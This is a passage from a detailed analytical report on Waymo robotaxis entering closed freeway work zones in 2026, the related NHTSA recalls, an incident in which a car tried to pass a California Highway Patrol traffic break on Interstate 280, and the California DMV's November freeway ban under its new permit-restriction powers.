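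Koopman has the stronger argument. A system that drives past a closure sign has failed at driving, whatever the map shows, and Waymo later listed the April events in the history of the defect. Waymo's side has some merit, since six cars missing signs for planned closures might look like a gap in the company's closure data, which it could fill without changing the driving software. A recall in April would not by itself have stopped the Bay Area cars from driving between the cones, because their software would have been the same. But regulators and riders would have learned about the problem a month earlier, and Waymo would have had to describe a repair that others could compare with what happened next.

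### What the update changed

Waymo began sending out the new software on 16 June, a day before the date on NHTSA's letter. By 29 June every car capable of driverless operation had it. The July amendment lists the changes without linking them to particular faults, but most are easy to match to a fault.

| What went wrong | What Waymo changed |
|---|---|
| Cars drove past ramp-closure signs | Better identification of planned work zones, to keep cars out of them |
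| The software did not recognise a closure | Better recognition of freeway work zones |
| The software put avoiding another hazard first | More weight on staying out of work zones |
| Cars drove at speed inside a work zone | Lower speed when a car detects that it may be in one, and more ability for remote staff to help |
| A car sped away from police, by Slade's account | Better response to emergency vehicles when a car detects that it may be in a work zone |

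This repair was much broader than the one in April. It was meant to keep cars out of work zones and to limit the danger if one entered anyway. Slowing down is useful even when a car has detected only a possible work zone.

Three of these changes, however, depend on the car recognizing the work zone or closure. The lower speed and the better response to police start only when the car detects that it may be in a work zone, and the new ranking can give weight to a closure only if the car has detected it. If recognition fails completely, the only remaining protections are the advance list of work zones, which covers only planned ones, and the chance that a remote worker notices the car in time.

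The amended form still gave no cause for the defect. The committee's condition for lifting the restriction had been that the company identify the root causes, which it may well have done internally. The public description covers what the software did wrong, but not why engineers had not caught a badly set priority before the cars carried passengers, or why the April measures had missed it.

### Back on the freeway

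Waymo told NHTSA that it "began to resume freeway operations" on 25 June, four days before the last cars had the update. It did not say who was in the cars. Passengers had to wait another month, so the June trips were most likely test drives or employee rides, which is how Waymo usually opens a service.

Public freeway rides resumed on 29 July, 71 days after the committee's restriction. They started in Phoenix, and Waymo said that Miami, Los Angeles and the Bay Area would follow "soon", according to Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026). Riders had to join an interest list in the app and wait for approval. Even after approval, a car might stay off the freeway "for reasons known ahead of time", which could include a planned closure.

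Waymo brought freeway rides back gradually. In a statement to TechCrunch, quoted by Gizmodo, it said it was resuming freeway operations across its whole service area, "including areas with construction". A spokesperson expected freeway rides to return in San Francisco and Los Angeles within days. Waymo was therefore relying on the new software to handle work zones, rather than keeping its cars away from them.

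Waymo described the updates as "designed to improve performance around freeway construction zones", but neither the amendment nor the statement to TechCrunch included results. Waymo could have reported how the new software handled recreations of the 13 incursions, or how many freeway work zones its cars had passed since 25 June and how many they had entered. NHTSA's letter required eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones, but these cover the number of repaired units, and Waymo had already repaired all of them.

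Five weeks of freeway driving before the public return could have provided useful evidence, though less than the mileage might suggest. If cars pass *n* different closures without an incursion, and the risk is the same at each one, the usual statistical rule of thumb puts the true rate below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A clean record at 300 closures would show only that the rate was probably below one in a hundred. Sending 50 cars past the same cones adds little, because they all run the same software and will tend to make the same decision. The strength of the evidence depends mostly on the number and variety of closures the cars passed, which Waymo did not publish.

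### What the DMV did in May

Waymo has always described the May pause as its own choice. It told CNBC in a statement that it had "voluntarily restricted" freeway operations and decided to file a "voluntary" recall. NHTSA did not order the recall, but the law required Waymo to file once it had found a safety defect.

In November, DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman said the latest incidents had come after "prior restrictions and corrective actions implemented following similar incidents on May 18, 2026", as quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. Groveman did not say who had implemented what, so he could have meant that the DMV restricted Waymo in May, or equally the restriction that Waymo placed on itself.

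Until April 2026, when a company broke the DMV's rules, the agency could only suspend or revoke its permit. New regulations that took effect on 28 April, less than three weeks before the Bay Area incursions, allowed the DMV to impose narrower limits, including a ban on driving on one type of road. To have a restriction lifted, a company must send the DMV data showing how it has dealt with the problem.

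Two official documents suggest that the DMV did not use this power in May. On 8 June, the same day Waymo decided on the recall, a committee of the state legislature held a hearing on the new regulations. Its background paper, the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), reported that the DMV had only ever taken two actions against makers of driverless cars, and that these concerned Pony.ai and Cruise. In August, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) traced Waymo's DMV approvals up to the larger territory of November 2025 and mentioned no freeway restriction. Neither document is conclusive. The Assembly's paper might have missed a decision only three weeks old, and the commission was reviewing a passenger safety plan, so it had little need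 to mention a temporary limit. Still, a formal restriction on the state's largest driverless service would have been the first notable use of the new powers, and a hearing about those powers would have been the obvious place to mention it.

Waymo and the DMV may also have made an informal arrangement. In August 2023, after a series of disruptive incidents, the DMV worked with Cruise to cut the company's fleet by 50%, a reduction the Assembly's paper calls voluntary. If something similar happened in May 2026, Waymo could truthfully call its pause voluntary and the DMV could also truthfully refer to prior restrictions. But there is no direct evidence of such a deal, and Waymo's filing attributes both freeway restrictions to the company's own committee.

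The police had few formal options that night. Officers in California could not yet send a driverless-car company a "notice of noncompliance", the equivalent of a traffic ticket. The DMV gave 1 July as the starting date for these notices, according to KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets*, although the Assembly's paper gives 1 January. A company that receives a notice has to pass it on to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. Without such notices, the DMV had to learn about the incursions on 18 May from Waymo, the highway patrol or the news.

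Waymo's amended filing mentions no DMV condition or approval for the return to freeways. Most likely, Waymo restricted itself, told the regulators, repaired the software and decided on its own when the cars were ready. Without a formal restriction, Waymo had nothing to ask the DMV to lift, so the DMV had no occasion under the new rules to demand data on whether the repair worked.

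## October to early November 2026: closed lanes and a police traffic break

Waymo's June repair did not keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes. The company recorded eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November 2026. On 9 November, three more cars drove into lanes that a crew had coned off for construction. Between those two groups of events, a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to get around California Highway Patrol (CHP) cars that were holding back traffic, and this was the incident that made the news.

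### Eleven events in 40 days

The chronology comes from the Part 573 report that Waymo filed on 19 November for recall 26E086. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes parts of the report. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the same counts and adds that Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. Both give dates and numbers for the 11 events but no roads or cities. The DMV and the CHP supplied the only two locations, and those incidents may overlap with the eight events in the first row below.

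| Date | What happened | Place | Driving system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight closed-lane events | Not reported | Fifth and sixth generation |
| 5 November | Three cars entered a construction closure | US 101 near Burlingame | Not reported |
| 6 November | A car tried to pass a police traffic break | Interstate 280 near John Daly Boulevard | Not reported |
| 6 November | Waymo updated its software | n/a | Not reported |
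| 9 November | Three cars entered coned-off lanes | Not reported | Not reported |

An "event" probably means one car. Waymo counted the Phoenix incursions that way in the spring, and Gizmodo put the total at 11 robotaxis in its headline about the new recall.

Incursions were about as frequent as before. Waymo listed 13 in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Waymo has not published how many freeway closures its cars passed in each period, which a fair comparison would require. The fleet had grown by the autumn and Austin had joined the freeway markets, so the risk at each closure may well have fallen.

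The chronology begins 64 days after Waymo started taking passengers back onto freeways. Those two months may be weak evidence that the repair worked, because the return was gradual and the cars may not have met many unusual closures.

Waymo intended the 6 November update to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", a phrase quoted by Wilkins. Exposure depends on where the cars go, so the phrase suggests that Waymo was steering them away from closures it knew about, much as it had in April. If so, Koopman's June objection to relying on lists of closures also applied to the update. Avoiding known closures could also explain how Waymo produced the update so quickly if the Burlingame incursions the day before prompted it, but Waymo may equally have been working on it since the October events.

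Three days later, three cars entered coned-off lanes. They may not have had the new software yet, so this doesn't necessarily mean the update failed. In June, Waymo took 13 days to update every car, and the available accounts of the November update give only one date.

### Burlingame: one event or two?

On 5 November, three Waymo cars "entered an active construction closure" in Burlingame, a few miles south of San Francisco International Airport, according to the DMV statement in the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo did not dispute this. Its spokesperson referred to "recent freeway construction zone encounters" on US 101 and said that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit. The two statements leave out how the cars got in, how fast they were going and how they got out.

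Waymo dates its event 9 November, four days from the date the DMV gives for its own. Both involved three cars and a construction closure, so they could be the same event, with either the DMV or Waymo wrong about the date.

The order of events suggests that the Burlingame event and Waymo's three-car event were probably separate. The DMV placed Burlingame on the day before the Interstate 280 incident of Friday 6 November. Waymo placed its three-car event after the software update, also on 6 November. If these were one event, either the DMV or Waymo got both the date and the sequence wrong while explaining a formal legal step.

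The matching number of cars is weaker evidence than it seems, because the spring incursions also came in clusters, and two groups of three within a week would not be very surprising.

The best argument for a single event is that the DMV did not mention 9 November in its statement to the Associated Press, where it cited only 5 November, 6 November and the similar incidents of 18 May. Three cars in a coned-off lane two days before the ban, and after another update, would have been strong evidence for the department. But the 9 November cars may have been in Phoenix, Miami or Austin, where the DMV has no authority, or Waymo may not yet have told the department about them.

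The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* gives a third version, in which the three cars entered work zones near Burlingame "on separate occasions", possibly on different dates. But the site summarises other outlets' reporting, and the DMV itself describes a single closure. Paoletto, working from a DMV email, also describes three cars and one closure, but gives no date.

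There were probably two events, but the public evidence is not conclusive. Knowing where the 9 November incursions happened would help considerably.

Whether there were one or two events affects what the Burlingame incident shows about the repairs. If there were two, the Burlingame cars were most likely three of the eight that Waymo counted up to 6 November. They would have entered the closure before the November update, so they would be evidence against the June repair only. If there was one event, on 9 November, the incursion that the DMV cited happened after both repairs. The total would be 11 in either case, provided Waymo's list includes Burlingame.

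### How a traffic break works

Police run a traffic break when someone needs to be on the freeway for a few minutes, for example to pick up a fallen ladder. Setting out a line of cones would take longer than the job and put more people next to moving cars.

An officer joins the freeway some distance before the hazard, switches on the patrol car's lights and gets in front of the traffic. The officer then weaves from one edge of the road to the other while slowing down. Drivers behind cannot pass without cutting across the patrol car's path, so they slow down too. The cars in front keep going at normal speed and leave an empty stretch of road behind them. Once the last of them has passed the hazard, a worker or a second officer can step into the lanes.

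The time available is

T = D/v − D/u,

where D is the distance from the start of the break to the hazard, v is the speed of the patrol car and u is the speed of the traffic that drives on ahead. If an officer starts two miles back and slows to 20 mph while the traffic ahead continues at 65 mph, the patrol car takes 6 minutes to reach the hazard and the last free car takes about 1.8. That leaves a little over four minutes. If the job needs longer, the officer can start farther back, drive more slowly or bring the traffic to a complete stop.

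The traffic break works only if no driver gets past it. A driver who did would have an empty freeway ahead and a reason to speed up. At 65 mph, that driver would cover the last mile to the person in the road in 55 seconds.

A traffic break is difficult for an ADS in a different way from a work zone. It has no cones or warning signs, and it won't appear on a map of planned closures. The patrol car weaves slowly across the lanes, leaving space first on one side and then on the other, with clear road ahead. Changing lanes to overtake would be sensible with any other slow vehicle, but here the software has to infer from the flashing lights and the weaving that every lane is closed, including the empty ones.

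### What the car did on Interstate 280

On 6 November, the CHP was clearing debris from northbound Interstate 280 near John Daly Boulevard, just south of the San Francisco city line, according to Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. Patrol cars had formed a moving blockade to hold traffic behind them. Someone in the first row of that traffic filmed a Waymo robotaxi trying to pass the patrol cars.

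*Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026) describes the video as showing the Waymo passing other cars and getting dangerously close to a CHP vehicle. The Waymo then appeared to try to pass the patrol cars, and at one point had its turn signal on. Potter describes it edging towards an opening near the police and then holding back. Rivers adds that it drove briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked that route. The officers closed the gap, and the Waymo returned to the stopped lane and stayed there.

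*Waymo Encounters Police Blockade And Speeds Right By* (Woodard, 2026) therefore has a headline that is wrong about how the encounter ended, although the article's summary says only that the car "tried getting around" the police. Maxwell describes the car speeding past traffic and Potter describes it edging forward, which could both be true of different moments. The detail about the shoulder is less certain, since only Rivers mentions it, more than three weeks later.

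It is also unclear whether the car would have stopped by itself, because the officers moved across first. The car held back near the opening, which may mean that the software was already abandoning the manoeuvre or that the car was waiting for more room.

The television station ABC7 shared the video on Tuesday 10 November, and it had more than 3.3 million views a week later. The CHP had not commented when Maxwell wrote about the video on 11 November, but later confirmed the sequence of events to local media. The DMV described it only as an incident involving CHP vehicles. Waymo addressed the US 101 closure in its statement to the Associated Press but did not explain what happened on Interstate 280.

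In *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, Barmann (2026) wrote that the car "couldn't recognize" the blockade. This is plausible if it means the software did not correctly interpret what the police were doing. The software almost certainly detected the patrol cars, because the Waymo signalled and manoeuvred around them without hitting one. It may have treated them as ordinary slow vehicles, or it may have identified them as police but given too little weight to staying behind them, and the video would look the same either way.

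Barmann was also surprised that an incident at freeway speed had taken so long to happen. If Elliot Slade's account of his ride through a work zone in May is right, one had already happened, and the police were involved then too.

The police had more formal powers in November than in May, but these were of little use during the traffic break, when blocking the car was the quickest remedy and worked. Under the rules Maxwell summarises, a driverless-car company must keep an emergency line on which first responders can reach a remote operator within 30 seconds. Local officials can also order a company to clear its cars from an area within two minutes. But an officer weaving across a freeway can't easily make a phone call, and 30 seconds is a long time when a car is already moving towards a gap. A two-minute order is too slow for a road closure that may last four minutes and moves with the traffic.

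### Did the spring defect return?

The 9 November incursions look much like those of 18 May, when several cars also entered freeway lanes that a crew had marked off with cones. The accounts of the autumn events include no cases of cars driving past ramp-closure signs, as six did in Phoenix in April. That part of the problem may have ended, either because the June repair worked or because Waymo had better information about planned closures.

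Waymo's descriptions of the two defects overlap only partly. The spring NHTSA filing described both a wrong ranking of hazards and a failure to recognise the construction zone. The autumn description is "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes. Wilkins attributes that phrase to the DMV, but his link leads to Waymo's recall filing, and the phrase reads like a manufacturer's description of a defect.

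Both descriptions include the recognition problem. The autumn phrase doesn't explicitly include the wrong ranking of hazards, although "failing to avoid" is broad enough to cover it. Waymo may have largely corrected the ranking in June but left enough of the recognition problem to cause new incursions. That would fit a repair that relied so heavily on the car detecting the closure first.

Another part of the June repair may have helped by slowing some cars down, as Waymo intended. NHTSA's summary of the spring defect said a car might enter a work zone and "continue driving at speed". The Machine Record's paraphrase of Waymo's explanation of the autumn recall describes a car entering a closed lane and continuing to drive, but doesn't mention speed. This is very thin evidence, because a second-hand summary may have left out that detail, and Waymo has not released the cars' speeds.

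The autumn wording is also broader, because police or a road crew can close a lane without any construction. The Interstate 280 incident could therefore count as a closed-lane event, and the period covering Waymo's eight events ends on the day it happened. Waymo may have included it among the eight, but the period may also end that day only because that was the date of the update.

Sixth-generation cars were involved this time. Wilkins writes that each of the eight events involved fifth- and sixth-generation systems, which can't be true if each event involved only one car. The filing most likely covers some cars of each generation. The number from each generation is not public, and neither is the generation of the cars at Burlingame, on Interstate 280 or in the 9 November lanes.

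Both generations of cars entered closed lanes, although they have different sensors. This makes the older cars' cameras or lidars a less likely explanation and a shared cause more likely, such as the driving software, the data Waymo trained it on or the closure information Waymo sends to the cars.

It also makes the June repair harder to judge. The spring recall covered only fifth-generation systems, as InsideEVs noted, and Waymo has not said whether it made the same changes to the newer vans. If it did not, any sixth-generation incursion in October involved a system that Waymo had never repaired. The fifth-generation incursions are the better test, because every driverless car of that generation had the new software by 29 June. Some of those cars still entered closed lanes.

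The most likely explanation for those cars is that part of the spring defect had survived. The DMV took a similar view when it spoke of "recurring incursions", although it was judging the cars' behavior on the road and did not need to show that the same code was at fault. A car could also fail at a new closure because retraining had corrected its handling of one kind of layout and worsened its handling of another. To establish which cause was responsible, Waymo's engineers would have to recreate the autumn closures in simulation and compare how the software from before and after June handled them.

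The Interstate 280 incident looks more like a case the repair didn't cover. The June change to how cars respond to emergency vehicles applied in suspected work zones. On Interstate 280, the police were closing the road with their own cars, so nothing may have triggered the new response.

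## 11 November 2026: the California DMV's order

On Wednesday 11 November, five days after the Interstate 280 incident, the DMV restricted two of Waymo's permits with immediate effect. These were its deployment permit, under which it carries paying passengers, and its driverless testing permit, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). Waymo could no longer operate or test a driverless car on any freeway in California. Potter mentions only the deployment permit, but restricting that permit alone would have let Waymo keep testing driverless cars on the same freeways.

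Waymo's taxis could still drive themselves on surface streets. The company could also keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in the car, and Paoletto reported that it planned to. This testing falls under a third permit, for cars with a test driver in the driver's seat who can take over immediately, and the DMV did not name that permit among those it restricted. KQED's statement that the DMV had restricted Waymo from "operating or testing its autonomous vehicles" on freeways is therefore slightly too broad.

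### From the Vehicle Code to a freeway ban

California prohibits running a vehicle in autonomous mode on a public road except as section 38750 of the Vehicle Code and the DMV's regulations permit, according to the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*. The legislature created that section in 2012. The DMV's detailed rules are in Title 13 of the state's code of regulations, where Article 3.7 covers testing and Article 3.8 covers deployment. The DMV could therefore take Waymo off the freeways by withdrawing part of the company's permission, without a new law or a court order.

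Section 228.22 of the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations* lets the DMV restrict a company's permit when a problem does not call for suspending the whole permit. The DMV can cut the company's fleet, shorten its hours, require a test driver in the car or shrink its operational design domain (ODD). The section lists road type as one example of how to shrink an ODD.

The DMV normally has to give 30 days' written notice before it restricts a deployment permit. It can act without notice on nine grounds, the last of which is a finding that the deployment "poses an imminent hazard". Testing permits have a different timetable.

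| Permit and type of action | Notice | When the company must ask for a hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment, ordinary | 30 days | Within 10 days, to be heard before the order takes effect |
| Deployment, imminent hazard | None | Within 5 days; the DMV must hold the hearing within 21 days of the request |
| Testing, ordinary suspension or revocation | 15 days | Within 60 days |
| Testing, imminent hazard | None | Within 60 days |

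In its press statement, as quoted in news reports, the DMV referred to an "imminent hazard to public safety" but did not cite a section. Two sections of Article 3.8 could apply. Section 228.22 allows an immediate restriction on a deployment permit, but oddly requires the hazard to come from "autonomous vehicle testing". Section 228.24 refers to deployment, so it is the safer basis for an order against a taxi service. The choice makes little practical difference because the company has the same right to a hearing under either section.

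The DMV had less discretion over the testing permit. Once it finds that a company's testing poses an imminent hazard, it "shall immediately" suspend, revoke or restrict the permit, whereas the equivalent rule for deployment uses "may".

### What counts as an imminent hazard

The DMV can act before anyone is hurt. The California DMV testing rules define an imminent hazard, for both articles, as an operating condition that presents "a substantial likelihood that a severe injury" may occur, or that an existing severe injury may get worse, if operations continue before the DMV can finish investigating the risk.

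The DMV therefore has to judge what could happen before an investigation ends, and it can act before anyone knows the cause. This suits software faults well, because engineers may need weeks of simulation to find out why a car crossed a line of cones, and without a restriction the cars would stay on the road meanwhile.

Thirty days' notice would have left time for about eight more closed-lane events nationwide, based on the 11 Waymo counted in the 40 days to 9 November. Some would have been outside California, and Waymo might have stopped on its own, as it did in May, but the DMV could not rely on that.

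The definition is strict in requiring that the likely injury be severe. On the slower route, the DMV can act on an "unreasonable risk" of an accident or any injury. *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), by the law firm Covington, points out that the rules do not define "unreasonable risk". The DMV therefore has wide discretion if it gives a month's notice, but must meet a narrower test to act at once.

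The DMV can also act immediately if the driving system is under an open federal recall, but only against the recalled vehicles. It probably could not use this ground on 11 November, because Waymo had finished the June repair and did not file the next recall until 19 November.

### The DMV's reasoning and Waymo's reply

The DMV based its finding on "recurring incursions" into active construction zones "where construction workers, vehicles and equipment are present". With people on foot in the closed lanes, a collision could easily cause a severe injury. Waymo had restricted its own operations and changed its software after 18 May, but its cars entered closed lanes again, which made a collision more likely.

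The DMV would have known what the June repair was meant to do, because its deployment rules require companies to send it a copy of each Part 573 report on the day they file the report with NHTSA.

KQED paraphrased DMV spokesman Jonathan Groveman as saying that the traffic break "also contributed to the order", but the quoted finding concerns only construction zones. One car that the police managed to block is much weaker evidence of a pattern. The incident still affected what the DMV wants Waymo to prove.

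Waymo replied that nobody was hurt and nothing was hit on US 101. Potter also quotes the company calling the episodes "largely isolated incidents".

The legal test concerns likely harm, so the absence of injuries does not settle it, but it is evidence of how likely harm is. Waymo's two recall filings listed 24 events in 2026, with no reported injuries. By the same rule of thumb that applies to clean records at closures, 24 events without a reported injury would put the chance of an injury below 3/24, or one in eight, per event with 95% confidence. That limit is not very reassuring when the events are happening almost twice a week. The true limit is probably higher, because several cars entered the same closures and their outcomes were not independent.

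The phrase "largely isolated" is harder to defend, because the events were about as frequent in the autumn, after a software repair, as they were in the spring.

The DMV has not said how close the cars came to anyone or how fast they were going, which weakens its public case. A car that drives slowly through an empty buffer is much less dangerous than one that passes a crew at 65 mph. The finding still looks reasonable, because Waymo had tried a broad repair, there was no public explanation of why it had failed, and a worker might have been in a car's path at the next closure.

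Waymo's conduct in May also supports the DMV. Its safety committee restricted freeway driving the day after the Bay Area incursions. But by Waymo's chronology, its cars were still on freeways on 9 November, four days after the Burlingame incident.

### Challenging the order

If Waymo received the order on 11 November, it had until Monday 16 November to request a hearing on the deployment permit. The DMV would then have had to hold the hearing by 7 December at the latest. The department's director would preside or pick an officer from the DMV's staff to do so. Requesting a hearing would not suspend the restriction.

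The hearing can cover only whether one of the listed grounds exists. Waymo could dispute, for example, that its freeway driving posed an imminent hazard, but could not argue that the rules are unwise. Until 2026, a company also had to show why an immediate suspension should not continue. That requirement appears in the marked-up text of California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8* (2025) but not in the final version, so the article no longer states who has to prove what.

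Waymo has longer to contest the restriction on its driverless testing permit. The 60-day period that began on 11 November ends on 10 January 2027, but the California DMV's testing rules set no deadline for holding the hearing. After a hearing on either permit, a company can ask a court to review the decision under California's general law on administrative procedure.

Waymo did not mention a hearing in its public statement. It said it was working with the DMV and other state officials "diligently and responsibly to resume freeway operations". Cooperating is probably a better strategy than contesting the order. A hearing would take place inside the department that issued the order, and even if Waymo won, its cars would still drive into closed lanes. Waymo also has good reason to avoid a dispute because it needs the DMV's approval to deploy a new vehicle model or enlarge its territory.

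### What Waymo has to prove

The DMV must lift the restriction if it is satisfied with the data a company submits about its repair. It therefore can't keep Waymo's ban in place for an unrelated reason after accepting that the problem is solved. But the rules set no specific standard for the data and no deadline for a decision, and Potter noted that the DMV had given no timeline.

The DMV's demands cover more than the Burlingame closure. According to MyNewsLA, Waymo must provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other situations within their operational design domain (the conditions they are designed to drive in). The restriction will stay in place if the DMV finds remaining deficiencies or if new information shows that freeway driving is still an imminent hazard.

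A company must already certify much of this to get its permits. An applicant for driverless testing certifies that its system is designed to detect and respond to active emergency vehicles as the Vehicle Code requires. An applicant for deployment certifies something similar about road situations in general. After November, the DMV wanted evidence that the cars could do this in practice.

Waymo could not solve the problem simply by declaring freeway construction outside its ODD. Under the California DMV's deployment rules, companies list conditions in which their cars cannot drive reliably, and construction zones are one of the examples given. But a car has to recognise a construction zone before it can apply the exclusion. If the cars are failing to recognise these zones, the exclusion would have no effect at the closures that matter most.

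Freeway testing with a specialist is the most obvious source of evidence inside California. The specialist can stop a car from crossing the cones, and Waymo can record how often that was necessary. Some of this should reach the DMV anyway. Since late August 2026, companies that test with a driver have had to report monthly each time the driver took over because of a system failure, including the time, place and cause. "Construction" is one of the cause categories. A company might still argue that a misread cone was a poor decision by a working system rather than a "malfunction", the word the rules use, so the monthly figures could leave out some relevant cases.

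Waymo could return to freeways by having the restriction lifted, without applying for them from scratch. The procedure for lifting a restriction has no minimum mileage, which is sensible in this case because driving on open freeways provides very little evidence of how the system handles closures. A company that wants to add a new type of road to a deployment permit must file an amended application with an updated safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is acceptably safe. For a light vehicle, it must also drive at least 25,000 test miles.

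Because the order covers two permits, the DMV could also restore freeway access in stages. It could first allow driverless tests without paying passengers, review the results, and then allow the taxi service to resume. Waymo followed a similar sequence in June and July without needing outside approval for the second step, but now it would need the DMV's.

### The April 2026 rules

The DMV could impose a ban limited to freeway driving only because it had rewritten its regulations that spring. Under the old rule, *Suspension or Revocation of Permit* in the California Code of Regulations, it would have had to choose between stopping Waymo's whole driverless service in California and relying on the company to restrict its own service.

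Waymo was making more than a million passenger trips a month in California by September 2025, according to the California State Assembly paper. A full suspension would have stopped all of these trips because of a fault that had shown up on one type of road. A regulator may well hesitate to do that, and the cars would keep using the freeways in the meantime.

The new rules took almost two years to complete. The DMV issued a first draft in August 2024. It opened formal comment on 25 April 2025, revised the text twice, and closed the last comment period on 5 February 2026, according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*.

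The same package of regulations opened the state to driverless trucks (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). In August 2026, the Teamsters (2026) announced a suit in Alameda Superior Court, arguing that the DMV's process was so flawed that the truck regulations must be repealed. A court could strike down those regulations alone. But the DMV's power to restrict permits came from the same rulemaking, so a ruling against the whole package could put that power at risk too.

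The DMV could have imposed a narrower freeway ban. Crews close many lanes at night, so it could have barred the cars from freeways only during those hours. It could also have limited the ban to the Bay Area, where both of the November incidents it cited happened. But a night-time ban would not have covered daytime closures and traffic breaks. A Bay Area ban would have been enough only if the fault depended on location, and the cars in Los Angeles run the same kind of software.

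That last point could also support an argument that the DMV should have gone further, since the cars use much of the same software on surface streets. If they can't reliably recognise a closed lane, they may also be unsafe around road works in a city. The best answer is that cars have far more room to stop at city speeds, and every event in Waymo's spring filing was on a freeway or its ramps. Surface streets still carry risk, but there was much less evidence of an imminent hazard there.

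### The Cruise precedent

The DMV had learned the limits of its old powers from dealing with Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. The DMV negotiated a 50% cut to Cruise's fleet in August 2023, after the company's cars had blocked emergency responders, frozen at intersections and collided with a fire engine.

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw them into the path of a Cruise car. The car stopped, then moved again and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits with immediate effect, saying the company's vehicles "are not safe for public operation" (Hawkins, 2023, *California DMV suspends Cruise's robotaxi permit 'effective immediately'*). The California State Assembly paper says in one place that the DMV revoked the permit and in another that the DMV suspended it. Hawkins wrote at the time of the decision, so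 "suspended" is more likely to be right.

The DMV's wording closely followed the old regulation, which let it act at once if it found a company's vehicles "not safe for the public's operation". In April 2026 the DMV replaced that ground with "imminent hazard". The old phrase was not defined in the article and referred to how the vehicles had performed. The new one requires the DMV to forecast severe injury, which gives a company something more specific to dispute.

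In both the Cruise and Waymo cases, the DMV acted without notice and barred driverless operation under the same two permits, for deployment and for driverless testing. The Cruise order covered every road, while the Waymo order covered only freeways.

One reason for the difference is that the Cruise car had seriously injured someone. Another is trust, since the DMV acted against Cruise after claims that the company had misrepresented the crash by pausing a video before the part that showed the dragging. Misrepresenting safety information is a separate ground for immediate action under both the old and the new rules, and the DMV did not accuse Waymo of it in its November statement.

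The new powers would have made the most difference to Cruise in August 2023, when the DMV could have ordered the company to cut its fleet instead of negotiating the cut. They might not have changed the outcome in October. Cruise's taxis worked on city streets, so the DMV could not have restricted them by road type and still left a useful service. It could have required a test driver in every car, but that would also have ended driverless service.

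Cruise never regained its permit to operate without a human driver, and General Motors later stopped funding the service, so the case is a poor guide to how long Waymo's restriction will last. Waymo kept its surface-street business, which provides the income and driving data it needs to work on a fix.

### Six days before the announcement

The order took effect on 11 November, Veterans Day, a state holiday, but did not become public until Tuesday 17 November. The Interstate 280 video was spreading widely during those six days, and most people who watched it could not have known that the state had already acted.

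The sections on restrictions in the California DMV's deployment rules do not require the department to announce a restriction publicly. The company must notify the owners of the affected vehicles, but Waymo owns its whole fleet, so no one outside the company had to be notified. When a company applies to put driverless cars on the road, however, the DMV must give public notice and wait 30 days before approving the application.

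The department has not explained the delay. It may have waited for Waymo's five-day period to request a hearing to end. That would have happened on 16 November, the day before the news, but the timing could easily be a coincidence. Waymo had to obey the ban from the first day, but the delay kept construction crews and other road users from learning of a danger that the DMV had considered too urgent for ordinary notice.

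KQED is the most likely outlet to have broken the story, although another may have published first. The DMV emailed a statement to news organisations on 17 November. KQED's report has the earliest time among the first accounts, 12:27 pm in California. That is the time of an update, so the original version was earlier. *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (Campbell, 2026) followed at 1:57 pm, and a San Diego television station posted the Associated Press report ten minutes later.

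## 17 November to early December 2026: the national pause and two more recalls

California's ban applied only within the state, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. A spokesperson confirmed the national pause in an email to the Associated Press on 17 November. Two days later, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA. One concerned closed freeway lanes, a problem for which Waymo had no final repair. The other concerned intersections where a person directs traffic, which Waymo had already addressed with a software update.

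### What stopped and what continued

Waymo said it had "temporarily restricted commercial freeway rides in all markets" that offered them. Its spokesperson said the pause began in all five areas on Wednesday 11 November, but did not say how long it would last. According to ABC News, the DMV acted first and Waymo followed the same day.

Other reports are less exact about the date. Rivers says Waymo removed freeway trips nationwide "shortly" after the ban. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, published on Saturday 21 November, says the company did so "on Wednesday", which most readers would take to mean the 18th. That can't be right, because Waymo had told reporters about the pause on the 17th.

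Reports also use "highway" and "freeway" as if they meant the same thing. The summary of the story on ABC News says California banned the cars from "state highways", but the DMV's order covered freeways, which have ramps and no traffic lights. A state highway can be an ordinary street, such as El Camino Real, which runs through Peninsula towns roughly parallel to US 101. Waymo's cars could still use it. Hogan describes the fleet more accurately as running mainly on local roads and minor state highways.

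Waymo kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. A careful specialist takes over before the car reaches the cones, so Waymo has to use simulation to find out whether the car would have corrected itself.

The statement did not mention driverless freeway trips without paying passengers, such as employee rides. The DMV could not forbid these outside California, but Waymo probably stopped them too. Rivers describes the closed-lane recall's temporary remedy as removing the cars' ability to use highways at all.

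The reports from the Associated Press and Reuters give no figures for lost airport trips, longer journeys or changed fares. If Waymo still used July's waiting list for freeway rides, the pause affected only the riders it had approved. But the timing was bad for airport trips, because Thanksgiving fell on 26 November, fifteen days into the pause. The May pause had also begun before a holiday, the Memorial Day weekend.

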